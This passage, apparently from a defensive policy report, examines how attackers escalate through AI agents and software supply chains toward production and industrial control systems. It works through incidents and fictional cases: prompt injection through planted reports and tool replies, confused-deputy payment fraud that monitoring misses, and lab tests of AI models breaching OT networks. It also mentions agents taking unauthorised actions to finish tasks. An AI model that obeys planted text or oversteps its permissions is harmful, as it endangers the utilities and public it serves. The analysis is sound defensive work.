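Vercel lets customers mark environment variables as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading the values later. The attacker read variables without that mark, some of which may still have held sensitive data. Vercel told customers to treat any keys, database passwords and tokens in them as potentially exposed. It also warned that deleting a project would not stop an attacker from using a stolen key to get into the customer's production systems.

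Vercel reports that the attack affected a "limited subset" of customers and a small number of accounts it found later. It gives no total and does not say whether any belonged to public bodies or infrastructure operators. The office suite had hundreds of users across many organisations, so Vercel may not have been the only target.

Vercel publishes software packages that other developers build into their own products, so a malicious version could have spread the damage much further, as in the LiteLLM attack. Vercel checked its packages with GitHub, Microsoft and two other organisations and found no tampering. It closed the incident in October 2026. Customers' stored settings are the furthest point the attacker is known to have reached, and Vercel's account does not show that the attacker used them to enter a critical environment.

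### From development to production

The Drift attacker started in the systems where programmers write software and ended up with live customer data. Organisations normally separate the development environment, where developers change and test a system, from the production environment, which staff and the public use. This protects users from unfinished work, but finished work has to move from development to production, and an attacker can take the same route.

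Development and production servers often have different safeguards. A production server may require a second login factor, record every access and refuse connections from the internet. A development server may have shared passwords, outside contractors and freely downloaded packages, because developers need to experiment and nobody considers the server important. But if the development server can change the production system, the production system is only as well protected as the development server. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that poor segmentation between agents' environments lets an attacker move from one to another.

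Suppose the water agency in the earlier example develops the next version of its document assistant on such a server, and an attacker breaks in.

The most obvious way for an attacker to get from a development system into production is to change the code. The attacker adds a few lines that send a copy of every question to an outside address, and the build pipeline packages the new version and installs it in production. The assistant still answers correctly, so it passes its tests. Reviewing the source code might catch the change, but not if the attacker inserts it after the review. In the LiteLLM case, the malicious code never appeared in the official source.

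The developers may copy the agency's real library, including the PLC diagrams, to the development server to test whether the assistant finds the right documents. An attacker on that server can then read the diagrams without reaching production. If the developers prepare the searchable library on the same server and then copy it to production, they also copy any documents the attacker has planted.

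Deployment credentials are usually the most powerful of the three. A pipeline that installs software in production needs a key to change production systems. An attacker who steals the key can use it from elsewhere without leaving a trace in the source code. Hudson Rock's reconstruction of the European Commission breach points to this kind of theft. According to the company, the compromised scanner was running in a pipeline that set up Amazon cloud systems, and the pipeline's credentials probably gave the attackers administrative access.

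After the Drift attack, Salesloft removed secrets from its code and stopped using personal access tokens, a type of long-lived key, to reach GitHub. Mandiant checked the separation between Drift and Salesloft's main product and found only limited reconnaissance in the latter. The attacker had moved from Drift's code to its production systems but apparently did not cross between products. LiteLLM changed its release process after it was attacked, adding isolated environments and separating building from publishing more strictly.

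AI coding agents can read files and run commands on developers' computers, which makes those computers more exposed to attack. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of eight widely used coding agents. Planted text could make five of them run any command an attacker chose, without the developer's approval. Some of those products have probably improved since. The risk to production systems depends on what the developer's computer holds, which often includes credentials for the code repository and the pipeline.

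### AI-generated code

Coding assistants, which California's form lists as an example use case, create another way into production that requires no break-in. The assistant writes a program, a developer accepts it, and the organisation installs it through its normal process.

An assistant may write flawed code by accident, without any attacker influencing it. For example, a developer at the water agency might ask for a small web page where contractors can download their own inspection reports. If the page does not check whether a contractor is allowed to download the requested file, anyone who changes the file name in the web address can download the agency's engineering documents, such as a PLC diagram.

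An attacker might also use prompt injection or corrupted training data to make the assistant add a hidden login or a malicious library to otherwise useful code. The change would be submitted under the name of a trusted employee, who may not have read every line.

To remove a flaw of this kind, the organisation has to find the faulty code, correct it and install the corrected version everywhere it runs. That is harder if nobody recorded which programs an assistant helped to write, or if developers copied the same answer into several systems. Replacing stolen keys, the main remedy in the Drift and Vercel cases, does not remove the flaw.

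Human programmers make similar mistakes, and careful review can catch both. The published accounts of the LiteLLM, Drift, Vercel and European Commission breaches are good evidence that attackers steal credentials from software suppliers and build pipelines. But none of these accounts attributes a breach to AI-generated code, so they cannot show how often such code gives attackers access to production systems.

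## How borrowed access extends a compromise

An attacker who takes control of an agent, whether by planting text or by stealing a token from its vendor, can at first do only what the agent's accounts permit. If the water agency's document assistant had used an account that could read only pump manuals, the model might still have followed the hidden instructions in the contractor's report, but the assistant could not have copied the PLC diagrams or changed the chlorine dose. An agency has much more control over what an account can do than over whether a model follows planted text, and it has little influence over how skilled its attackers are.

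Permissions limit an attacker's first step more than later ones. An account that can only read data may still expose a password for another system, which is why the Drift attacker searched customers' exported data. An agent can also affect systems beyond its own access when people act on what it writes, as an operator would by carrying out the false chlorine order.

### How agents end up with too much access

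The Australian Signals Directorate wrote its May 2026 guidance with agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The guidance uses the term "privilege compromise" for an agent that gains more access than its job requires. This can happen without an attacker. The examples include a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

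Organisations often grant this access at the design stage because a missing permission produces an error that somebody has to fix, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until an attacker uses it. Agents can also inherit access by accident. If the water agency adds its assistant to the "engineering" user group to let it open the manuals, the assistant also receives all the group's other rights, including any that administrators add later.

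Access also tends to grow after launch. The assistant might begin as a search tool and gain its connector to the maintenance system a year later. It might then get temporary access to staff calendars for a project and keep it after the project ends. Approvers usually look only at the new permission, but the danger may come from the combination. Reading contractors' uploads poses little risk to the plant while the assistant can only answer questions, but becomes much riskier once the assistant can also edit work orders, even if its access to the uploads hasn't changed.

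According to the Australian Signals Directorate, attackers can steal an agent's keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. A shared key must carry every right that any of its agents needs, so an agent that sends meeting reminders may hold the same rights as one that pays suppliers. The log may not show which agent used the key. Cancelling the key stops every agent that uses it, which gives staff a reason to delay.

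A credential that never expires also gives an attacker more time to use it. Some of the credentials stolen in the Trivy campaign reportedly still worked nearly five months later. Credentials that expired after an hour would have been useless long before then.

Some applications check an agent's permissions only when it starts and then rely on the stored result, which is how the hijacked scheduling component in the earlier support-ticket example could keep making requests. A start-up check may be adequate for a conventional program that performs the same few actions every day, but an agent chooses its actions as it goes, partly based on text it has just read. An agent that starts the morning summarising tickets may be changing customers' account details by noon, even though the application never checked whether it should. If an administrator withdraws a permission at ten o'clock, an agent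 whose permissions were checked at nine may go on using it until somebody restarts the agent.

### Agents that rely on one another

An agent can also influence systems on which it has no account. Suppose the water agency runs two agents. One reads contractors' reports and writes summaries, and the other uses the summaries to schedule maintenance. The first agent can edit only its own summaries, so a review of its permissions would probably rate it low risk. But if the second agent accepts the summaries without checking them, an attacker who controls the first can decide which pumps get repaired.

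When one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who takes over the trusted agent can also influence the one that relies on it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes this as a form of scope creep that spreads. Requiring several agents to agree may not help, because a compromised agent may be able to exploit the procedure for reaching agreement. Two agents that read the same poisoned report may also agree on a wrong answer.

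When agents rely on one another, the cause of a bad decision is harder to find. One agent may plan a payment, a second may look up the details and a third may carry it out, each keeping its own records. An investigator then has to trace the payment back through all three agents to find where the false information came in.

### A confused deputy in the purchasing department

The guidance's fictional purchasing agent shows how several of these weaknesses combine. An organisation wants the agent to handle purchase approvals and write to suppliers with little human help. It gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker gets in by compromising a minor tool.

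The guidance does not specify the tool. Suppose it looks up suppliers' addresses, and neither it nor the attacker has access to the financial systems. The application puts the tool's replies into the model's context, so the attacker can add a note to an address claiming that the supplier has changed its bank account and that an invoice is overdue. If the model treats the note as true, the agent updates the supplier's record and approves the payment.

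The payment system checks whether the request comes from the purchasing agent and whether that agent may approve payments, and both checks pass. The system cannot detect that an outsider prompted the request, because the request identifies only the agent. The agent is therefore a confused deputy, like the water agency's assistant.

An attacker can sometimes produce the same result without compromising any component. In another example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation has an agent that installs security updates and can change files almost anywhere on its computers. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The employee is not in the IT group that is allowed to delete those logs, but the agent's permissions allow it, so the agent applies the update and deletes the logs.

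That employee destroyed evidence, whereas in the purchasing example the evidence survives but looks ordinary. The log might accurately record that the purchasing agent approved a payment at 14:02. The agent used its own valid account to do something it had permission to do. The entry would not show that the agent approved the payment because of a sentence in a tool's reply.

Monitoring software may miss the payment for the same reason. It typically learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alert when something differs, but this agent approves payments all day. Someone who logs in with a stolen password might trigger an alert by using an unfamiliar computer, whereas the purchasing agent's request comes from its usual server, possibly at its usual time.

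If the organisation kept a full record of what the model read, an investigator could find the attacker's note there. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that tools may act outside the part of the system the organisation monitors, so even that record may have gaps. The investigator also needs a reason to look, and may not have one until the real supplier complains about not being paid.

### The Binance theft

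In October 2026, hackers used a company's own AI tool while stealing about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It was one of the largest thefts on record. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea rejects the accusation. Most public information about the method comes from Binance's own report, published on 3 November.

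The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team clicked on a malicious search ad and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Apple computers (Muncaster, 2026, *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*). Binance noticed the problem, replaced the computer and changed the credentials of the engineer, whom its report calls Engineer A. But the hackers had already learned what Engineer A and several colleagues did, and new passwords could not undo that.

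In September, the hackers approached Engineer B, who was looking for a new job, through a genuine recruitment site. After interviewing with a fake company, Engineer B downloaded a coding assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malware that the computer's security software did not detect.

On 20 October, the hackers used Engineer B's computer to reach an internal AI tool, and used that tool to compromise the computers of Engineer A and a third employee, Engineer C. On Engineer A's computer they found a token that allowed them to deploy containers. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, so the token let the hackers run their own software on Binance's systems.

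Nine days later, the hackers logged in to Engineer C's computer, used the credentials stolen from Engineer A to deploy a container, and started a malicious script. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the script targeted the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes, five wallets had sent 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP to an address the hackers controlled.

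Stopping the theft took much longer. Suspending withdrawals did not block every route, because Binance also had to remove permissions the hackers had set up. It had no ready procedure for that and had to create one during the attack. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

Binance has disclosed little about the AI tool. An attacker on Engineer B's computer could reach it and use it to get into two colleagues' computers. The tool might have run commands on those computers, passed on a file that the colleagues opened, or revealed a password. The published accounts do not establish which of these happened or whether the tool was an agent.

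It is also unclear whether the hackers tricked a model with planted text or used the tool as Engineer B could. If the tool had rights that Engineer B lacked, it was a confused deputy. If it had only Engineer B's rights, the AI may have mattered little, and a shared file server might have been just as useful to the hackers. Binance later rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests the controls were weak but doesn't show what was wrong with them.

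The AI tool got the hackers into two computers, but they needed the deployment token to get from there to the wallets. They might have found another way to steal the token if the tool had not existed. Constantin's opening summary, that the hackers used the tool to take control of the wallets, skips several steps.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, also regards most of the attack as conventional. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the tampered installer, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and says none of them required an AI model. Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity during video calls, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to fake interviews. Most of the list matches Binance's timeline, but the claim that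 the permission was too broad is Segal's own judgement, and Engineer A may have needed that permission for work.

Outside investigators may fill some of the gaps. Binance has hired three security companies, Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains, to review its security, as Bulusu (2026) reported in *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*.

The case is good evidence that attackers can use an internal AI tool to move between employees' computers, but weak evidence about public infrastructure. Binance's wallets could send money anywhere within minutes, whereas an attacker trying to disrupt a water plant usually has to get past operators and industrial controllers that have no equivalent at an exchange.

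### Access as a directed graph

A list of each account's permissions would not have shown Binance that an attacker could reach its wallets through Engineer B's computer. To find such a route, an organisation has to look at how permissions connect. It can do so with a directed graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges).

Each system or account is a node. An arrow runs from one node to another if whoever controls the first can use a permitted action to affect the second or obtain what it holds. A foothold exposes every node an attacker can reach from it by following the arrows. To find these nodes, an analyst marks the foothold, then marks every node that an arrow leads to from a marked node, and repeats the second step until no new nodes turn up.

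At the water agency, the contractor's account can upload reports to the library. The assistant reads the library's contents and can edit orders in the maintenance system. If a technician once pasted login details for the remote-access server into a work order, much as Cloudflare's customers pasted tokens into support requests, then access to the maintenance system could lead to the remote-access server, and from there to the plant's PLCs. The contractor's account would therefore expose the PLCs, even though nobody decided to connect the two.

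Permission lists can also obscure the direction in which a compromise can spread. The agency's list shows that the assistant may read the library, so someone who controls the assistant can steal documents. However, text planted in the library can also compromise the assistant when it reads that text. An analyst who maps attacks only from the reader to what it reads will miss this second route, known as prompt injection. An agent that reads another agent's output can be compromised in the same way.

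The simplest version of the graph does not represent steps that require two things at once. The Binance hackers used Engineer C's computer together with Engineer A's credentials, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether either would have been enough alone. The graph also treats easy steps and nearly impossible ones the same way, so for a well-connected agency it may show almost everything exposing almost everything else.

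### Estimating the chance of harm

Adding probabilities to the arrows helps separate likely paths from unlikely ones. The figures below are invented. They describe two ways an attacker might disrupt the agency's water treatment within a year. The second starts with the vendor of a plug-in that books technicians' remote sessions and has its own account on the remote-access server.

| Path | Step | Chance, if the earlier steps succeed |
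|---|---|---|
| One | Planted text gives an attacker control of the assistant during the year | 0.3 |
| One | The attacker can reuse the assistant's standing token for the maintenance system | 0.5 |
| One | The attacker finds working login details for the remote-access server in an old order | 0.2 |
| One | The attacker uses the server to disrupt treatment | 0.1 |
| Two | An attacker takes over the plug-in's vendor during the year | 0.05 |
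| Two | The plug-in's account lets the attacker into the remote-access server | 0.4 |
| Two | The attacker uses the server to disrupt treatment | 0.15 |

A standing token stays valid until somebody cancels it. The last step is slightly more likely on path two because the plug-in's account has wider rights on the server than the technician's login.

An attacker has to complete every step of a path, so the analyst multiplies the steps' chances of success. Path one gives 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.003, and path two gives 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.003.

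Each figure after the first has to be a conditional probability, meaning the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. An attacker who has got through two steps is probably more capable than average, so if the agency used the success rate of all attackers for step three, it would probably underestimate the risk.

Either path is enough to cause harm. If the two are independent, the chance that neither succeeds is (1 − 0.003) × (1 − 0.003), and the chance that at least one succeeds is

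1 − (1 − 0.003)(1 − 0.003) ≈ 0.006.

This is about a 1 in 167 chance each year. If nothing changed for ten years, the chance of at least one success would be about 6%.

### When two paths share a credential

The calculation assumes that success on one path is independent of success on the other. That would be wrong if the assistant and the plug-in used the same token, because both paths would become harder if staff cancelled it and stay open if they forgot about it.

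This link alone would not increase the total. If each path still had a 0.003 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be at most 0.006, however closely the two were connected. If they always succeeded or failed together, it would be 0.003.

More seriously, a shared token adds an arrow to the graph. An attacker who takes over the assistant and reuses its token gains the plug-in's access to the remote-access server, and no longer needs to find a technician's login in an old order. If the plug-in's figures also apply to this route, its chance of success is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.009. An agency that left the shared token out of its graph would report a risk of 0.006, from the original two routes combined, when the true figure was at least 0.009.

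### How little is known about the probabilities

Small errors in the individual figures also multiply. If every chance on path one were twice as high, the result would be 16 times as high, at 0.048, or about one year in 21. If every chance were half as high, the result would be about one year in 5,300. Few agencies could say with confidence which result is closer to the truth.

Published incidents do not provide the missing numbers, because organisations mostly report attacks that succeeded. Binance is a partial exception. According to Muncaster, it said it had detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. This count cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because Binance has not explained what it counted as an attack or how far each one got, and the total cannot include any it failed to notice. Even a reliable rate for Binance would be a poor guide to the rate for a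 water agency, which attracts different attackers.

Laboratory tests have measured success rates for the first step of path one, but these depend heavily on the set-up. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, a model that resisted almost every fixed attack text often failed when the attacker could keep revising the text. To estimate the probability that an attack will succeed in a given year, an agency would also need to know how many attackers will try, how often, and how much they will know about its assistant.

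The chance that an attacker can reuse a token is easier to estimate. Staff can list the tokens an assistant holds, look up when each one expires and test whether it works from another computer. These checks may replace the invented 0.5 with a value close to 0 or 1.

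## From office networks to industrial control

The invented estimates for the water agency used a single figure for the step from the remote-access server to disrupted water treatment. That step requires an attacker to get onto the plant's control network and then make the equipment do something harmful. Getting onto the network is often easier than an organisation would expect from its network diagrams. Causing harm from there is usually harder, although AI is somewhat reducing the expertise needed.

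### Where the networks meet

Few organisations can cut a plant off from every other network, because technicians need to fix faults remotely at night and managers need production figures. Many set up a buffer between the office and the plant, called a demilitarised zone (DMZ). Computers on either side can exchange data with machines in the DMZ but cannot connect directly to those on the other side.

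The remote-access server usually sits in this buffer. A technician logs in to it from home and then opens a session on a plant computer. This gives the agency one entrance to guard instead of many, but anyone with a technician's stolen login can enter the plant network as that technician. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise operators to route any remote access for an AI system through this existing server.

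Shared accounts can make the buffer almost irrelevant. Organisations often keep employees' accounts in one central directory, which checks the password whenever someone logs in to a computer. If the plant's computers rely on the same directory, an attacker who gains administrator control of it from the office network can reset a plant engineer's password and log in as that engineer, even if the firewall between the networks is working perfectly. Separate directories don't fully solve the problem, since some engineers will use the same password for both.

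A historian, the database of past plant measurements, also connects to both networks. It receives readings from the plant and answers queries from the office. An attacker who takes over the historian gets its data. If the historian logs in to plant systems to collect readings, rather than only receiving them, the attacker also gets those logins.

Equipment vendors may connect to a plant through their own cloud services to monitor the machines they have sold. Such a link can bypass the office network and its DMZ. One vendor may also hold working connections to many customers' plants, which would concentrate access in the same way the Drift chat agent did.

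An attacker needs none of these crossings if a PLC is directly reachable from the internet. Attackers find such controllers with services that scan the internet for connected devices. Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos, notes that federal agencies have acknowledged that most PLC users do not know about the exposure, because an outside vendor introduced it (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). A water agency that maps every account and permission it knows about could therefore still miss a direct path from the internet to its pumps.

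Government auditors say that US federal agencies have not taken the security steps required for OT (Starks, 2026, *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*).

### What an AI project adds

An AI system that predicts equipment failures needs data from the equipment. In a fictional example from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, an operator wants to use AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. The system needs past sensor readings and maintenance records, and it has to process large amounts of plant data almost as soon as it arrives. The operator therefore has to open a connection out of the plant network or run the AI inside it.

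The danger depends largely on which side starts the connection. Suppose the water agency installs a similar system for its pumps on an office server. If that server logs in to the plant's historian to fetch readings, an attacker who takes over the server also gets a standing login to a plant system. If the plant instead sends copies of the readings to the server and accepts nothing back, the attacker gets only those copies.

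Even a connection that carries no commands can disrupt an industrial system. Office workers may barely notice a congested network, but a controller that receives readings late may act on outdated data. The agencies' fictional operator limits data collection to 80% of the network's bandwidth. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, notes that industrial systems can be so sensitive to unexpected traffic that even a failed attack could disrupt them. A compromised data collector might cause such a disruption by requesting too much data.

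Operators may acquire some AI features without planning to. A vendor may build them into a replacement controller or move supervisory software to the cloud. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that when vendors are not open about their products, customers may not know about functions that make outside connections or change how engineers normally work.

Like other permissions, an AI system's access to a plant can expand after the security review. Suppose a system that reads pump data is later allowed to adjust pump speeds to save electricity. An attacker who compromises that system can then affect the pumps without getting past any further security barrier.

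Mature projects of this kind are still uncommon. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a survey sponsored by two companies that sell industrial security. The 8% figure probably understates how many plants have new data links, because a small trial may need the same link as a finished system.

### What stolen plant documents are worth

The PLC diagrams that the water agency's document assistant could leak would help an attacker who later found a way into the plant.

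A PLC stores its settings as numbers at numbered addresses. An intruder who can read and change them may still not know which address sets the chlorine dose and which controls an indicator lamp. Changing them one at a time to find out could set off an alarm or stop the plant before the intruder learned much. A logic diagram shows what each address does. It may also show the value at which an alarm sounds, and so how far a setting can move before anyone notices.

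Other documents help with earlier steps. A network diagram shows which computers can reach the controllers. An equipment inventory lists models and software versions, which an attacker can compare with public records of known flaws.

With enough of these documents, an attacker can practise on a copy of the plant. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, have shown how well AI suits such work, though their purpose was defence. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, they used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, in far less time than it would otherwise have taken. Their agent reconstructs an attack from a report, and defenders then use it to test their safeguards and update them if necessary (PNNL, 2026). An attacker's copy would probably be cruder, but the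 attacker could make mistakes on it without alerting anyone.

Attackers can also use old sensor readings. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how an attacker could train a model on a plant's data and use it to generate false sensor readings. The control system would then adjust itself in ways that damage the equipment or the product. For example, if a tank's sensor appeared to show a low level, the controller might keep pumping until the tank overflowed. A predictive maintenance project collects years of a plant's sensor readings in one place, often outside the plant network. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that centralising operational data can help attackers design an attack with a more targeted effect. They add that a model trained on the readings may retain traces of them for longer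 than the operator would have kept the data.

An agency can cancel a stolen token in minutes, but it would have to redesign part of the plant to make a stolen logic diagram useless to an attacker. The attack may also come a year after the theft, when the agency may have already closed the original incident as a leak of office documents.

### What stands between access and damage

Physical equipment has limits that software cannot override. A dosing pump that can deliver at most twice the normal amount of chlorine will not deliver ten times as much, whatever number an attacker writes into the controller.

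Many industrial processes also take time to fail after an attacker interferes with them. If an attacker stopped the pumps that fill a 2,000-cubic-metre water tank, a full tank would supply a town drawing 200 cubic metres an hour for 10 hours. AI could shorten the break-in from days to minutes, but it would not make the tank drain faster. Operators of a turbine or a chemical reactor may have far less time to respond.

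Some plants have a separate safety system with its own sensors and logic. It shuts equipment down when conditions such as pressure become dangerous, even if the main controller is issuing the wrong commands. This works as long as the attacker cannot reach the safety system too. It protects better against damage than against disruption, because a safety shutdown may satisfy an attacker who only wants to interrupt the service.

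Staff can often keep a plant running by hand, at least for a while. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) describes a November report from the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition that cites the survey. Some of the other organisations could presumably run a reduced service, or last a day or two. AI may make this harder, because staff who rely on it can lose the skills they need to run equipment manually.

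All of this depends on someone noticing a problem. Proctor, quoted by Greig, warns of a process running in a state that nobody in the control room can see. CSET describes how falsified data could hide an attack in progress. A technician beside the tank could see it overflowing, but a small utility may have nobody on site at night.

Finally, an attacker has to know what to do with the equipment. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the expertise and effort needed to attack OT have often discouraged hackers, and that security experts think AI is dramatically lowering this barrier. CSET had earlier expected a narrower effect, arguing that using machine learning to model an industrial process would make good attackers better without helping less sophisticated ones.

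These views partly concern different skills. An attacker has to write a program that a controller will accept, which AI models can increasingly do. The attacker also has to know which change would harm people at a particular plant rather than just trip a shutdown. The public evidence that AI helps is much stronger for programming than for knowledge of the plant, unless the attacker has stolen the plant's documents.

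### Laboratory tests of AI attackers

In the tests and incidents described from here on, attackers use AI as a tool rather than compromising an organisation's own AI. These cases are relevant to escalation paths because an attacker can use the same tools from any foothold, including the machine running a hijacked assistant, to reach control equipment sooner.

In October 2026, the US government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton reported tests of frontier AI models, the most capable available, in an isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory. According to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026), the models met every objective in eight scenarios. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment. Starting from a compromise at the network's perimeter, they reached an industrial control network in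 just over 16 minutes.

Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, says the 16 minutes included both entering the control network and manipulating the equipment. Townsend says it included only reaching the network, which is the more cautious reading.

The result is good evidence that current models can move from an office network to industrial control systems without a human expert's knowledge of the particular system. It is weaker evidence of how long this would take at a working plant, where the defences may be different and staff may cut the connection. Because the models got a perfect score, the result also doesn't show which safeguards would have stopped them. Moving a piece of equipment in a laboratory also falls far short of harming a town's water supply.

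Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. It advertises more than 500 completed OT security assessments in *OT Cybersecurity for Business*. In September it launched Guile, a product that plants false cues on a network to draw attacking AI agents away from important systems. ExecutiveBiz reports that the firm also called for enforceable deadlines for infrastructure operators to show they are ready for AI-enabled attacks. Such deadlines would probably bring it customers. An independent laboratory should repeat the tests before anyone treats 16 minutes as typical.

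Booz Allen has tested a larger set of models on office networks, where many attacks on industrial systems begin. The October update of its Cyber Weapon Index (Booz Allen, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 gained full administrator control of the test network in every attempt, whether or not it started with login details. If an organisation's office and plant share a login directory, an attacker with that control could probably log in to many of the plant's computers too.

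Two of the 30 models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8, refused to carry out attacks when the testers lacked special authorisation. But attackers can choose another model, such as the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, which ranked seventh and runs on a user's own computer, where no provider can monitor or block it. A low rank is not very reassuring either. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 in September, but The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* argues that Booz Allen's own results with added attack software undercut the ranking.

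Frenos, Proctor's company, tested whether ten models could plan attacks on industrial systems. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to a given objective. Sabin reports nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Two rows of the table mention open-weight models, which anybody can download and run.

| Models | Successful attempts at a complete plan |
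|---|---|
| Three most successful models | About 90% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9–31.9% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Surprisingly, models considered to be at the frontier did much worse than the top three. Refusals might explain some of the difference, but Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check. The company's business is testing industrial security, and like Booz Allen it benefits from concern about such attacks. Its co-founder Harry Thomas said the researchers used a fairly simple set-up and that a better one could have improved the results.

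The scores measure plans, which can fail on real equipment. They also apply to an attacker who already has information about the target. Someone who had obtained a plant's diagrams from its AI assistant would be in a similar position, and could use the diagrams to rule out bad plans. A 5% success rate is much more useful to an attacker who can do that than to one who must test each plan on the plant and risk setting off an alarm.

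*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that Claude could help hackers develop ways to attack programmable logic controllers (PLCs) used by water utilities and other industries. Exploiting a flaw in one controller is only a step toward disrupting a plant, but that step used to require a specialist.

### When speed matters

Faster attacks leave defenders less time to respond. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* compares a conventional security team with an automated attacker. The team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval. The attacker had needed six minutes to take full control of the domain, the group of computers and accounts that one directory manages.

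If a plant's security team received an alert at the moment of the perimeter compromise and also took 45 minutes to get permission to act, an attacker as fast as the models in the OT tests would reach the control network about 29 minutes before that permission came. The comparison is rough because the two times come from different experiments, but it suggests that an operator should decide in advance who may disconnect the plant from the office network, and let that person do it without waiting for a meeting.

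Speed matters much less if an intrusion goes unnoticed. Cloudflare learned of the theft of its support cases six days after it happened, and an intruder with that much time does not need to cross in 16 minutes. In such a case, AI may help more through sustained work than through speed. Thomas told Sabin that once attackers are inside an industrial network, AI could help them map it quietly without the time constraints that human hackers face.

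AI may also increase the number of attackers. If a water agency's controllers were safe mainly because few people knew how to attack them, they would lose that protection even if each attack took as long as before.

### AI in attacks on utilities and governments

On 19 August 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and other US agencies issued an advisory about attacks on Siemens S7 controllers. Greig reports that unidentified attackers were scanning the internet for exposed controllers in the United States and using AI to write scripts that exploit them. The attackers disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools, which is effective in a plant because ordinary monitoring software queries controllers all day.

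The agencies called this an "active threat", but the activity they described was reconnaissance and the development of attack tools. They judged that the attackers were probably preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure later. The advisory lists stopped processes, damaged equipment and safety incidents as possible consequences, but Greig reports no confirmed case of these scripts causing any of them.

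The agencies also said that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop working scripts against industrial systems. Proctor called the activity the first half of an operation to cause physical effects and said the second half takes little effort once the first is done. That is plausible for an attacker who wants to stop a poorly protected pump, but less convincing for an attack meant to cause lasting damage, which still has to get past safety systems and the limits of the equipment.

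About two weeks before the advisory, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions that allegedly involved Iranian hackers targeting PLCs. Greig writes that the advisory appears to show that the campaign extends beyond the water sector, but the agencies did not attribute the Siemens activity to anyone. Greig does not report that the water utility intruders used AI, so these intrusions should not count as evidence of AI-enabled attacks.

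Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. It does not name the country or the organisations.

An earlier attack, on several Mexican government organisations, began in December 2025. In late February 2026, researchers at the security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the attack and found substantial evidence that an unknown attacker had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of it. The industrial security company Dragos helped to investigate a related intrusion at a municipal water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes that intrusion as an early real-world case of an attacker using commercial AI tools to identify and target an OT environment.

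An intruder in an office network may see hundreds of servers with uninformative names and not realise that one of them provides a route to a plant's pumps. A model with broad technical knowledge can recognise the names of industrial products and explain what they do, so an attacker who came only for office data might also discover the plant's systems. Dragos describes an attacker identifying and targeting industrial systems, which falls well short of operating them.

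## Harm without an intruder

An organisation can suffer many of the same harms without anyone attacking it. A generative AI system may give a false answer that a person or another program acts on. An agent may also take an unauthorised action to help finish a task. Security tools that look for intruders may miss both, since there is no stolen password or planted instruction to find.

### From a wrong ratio to the water supply

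Suppose an operator at the water agency asks the document assistant how much chlorine solution to add to the water. The figures in this example are invented. The target is 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre of water, or 2,000 grams per 1,000 cubic metres. The solution contains 100 grams of chlorine per litre, so the correct dose is 20 litres of solution per 1,000 cubic metres.

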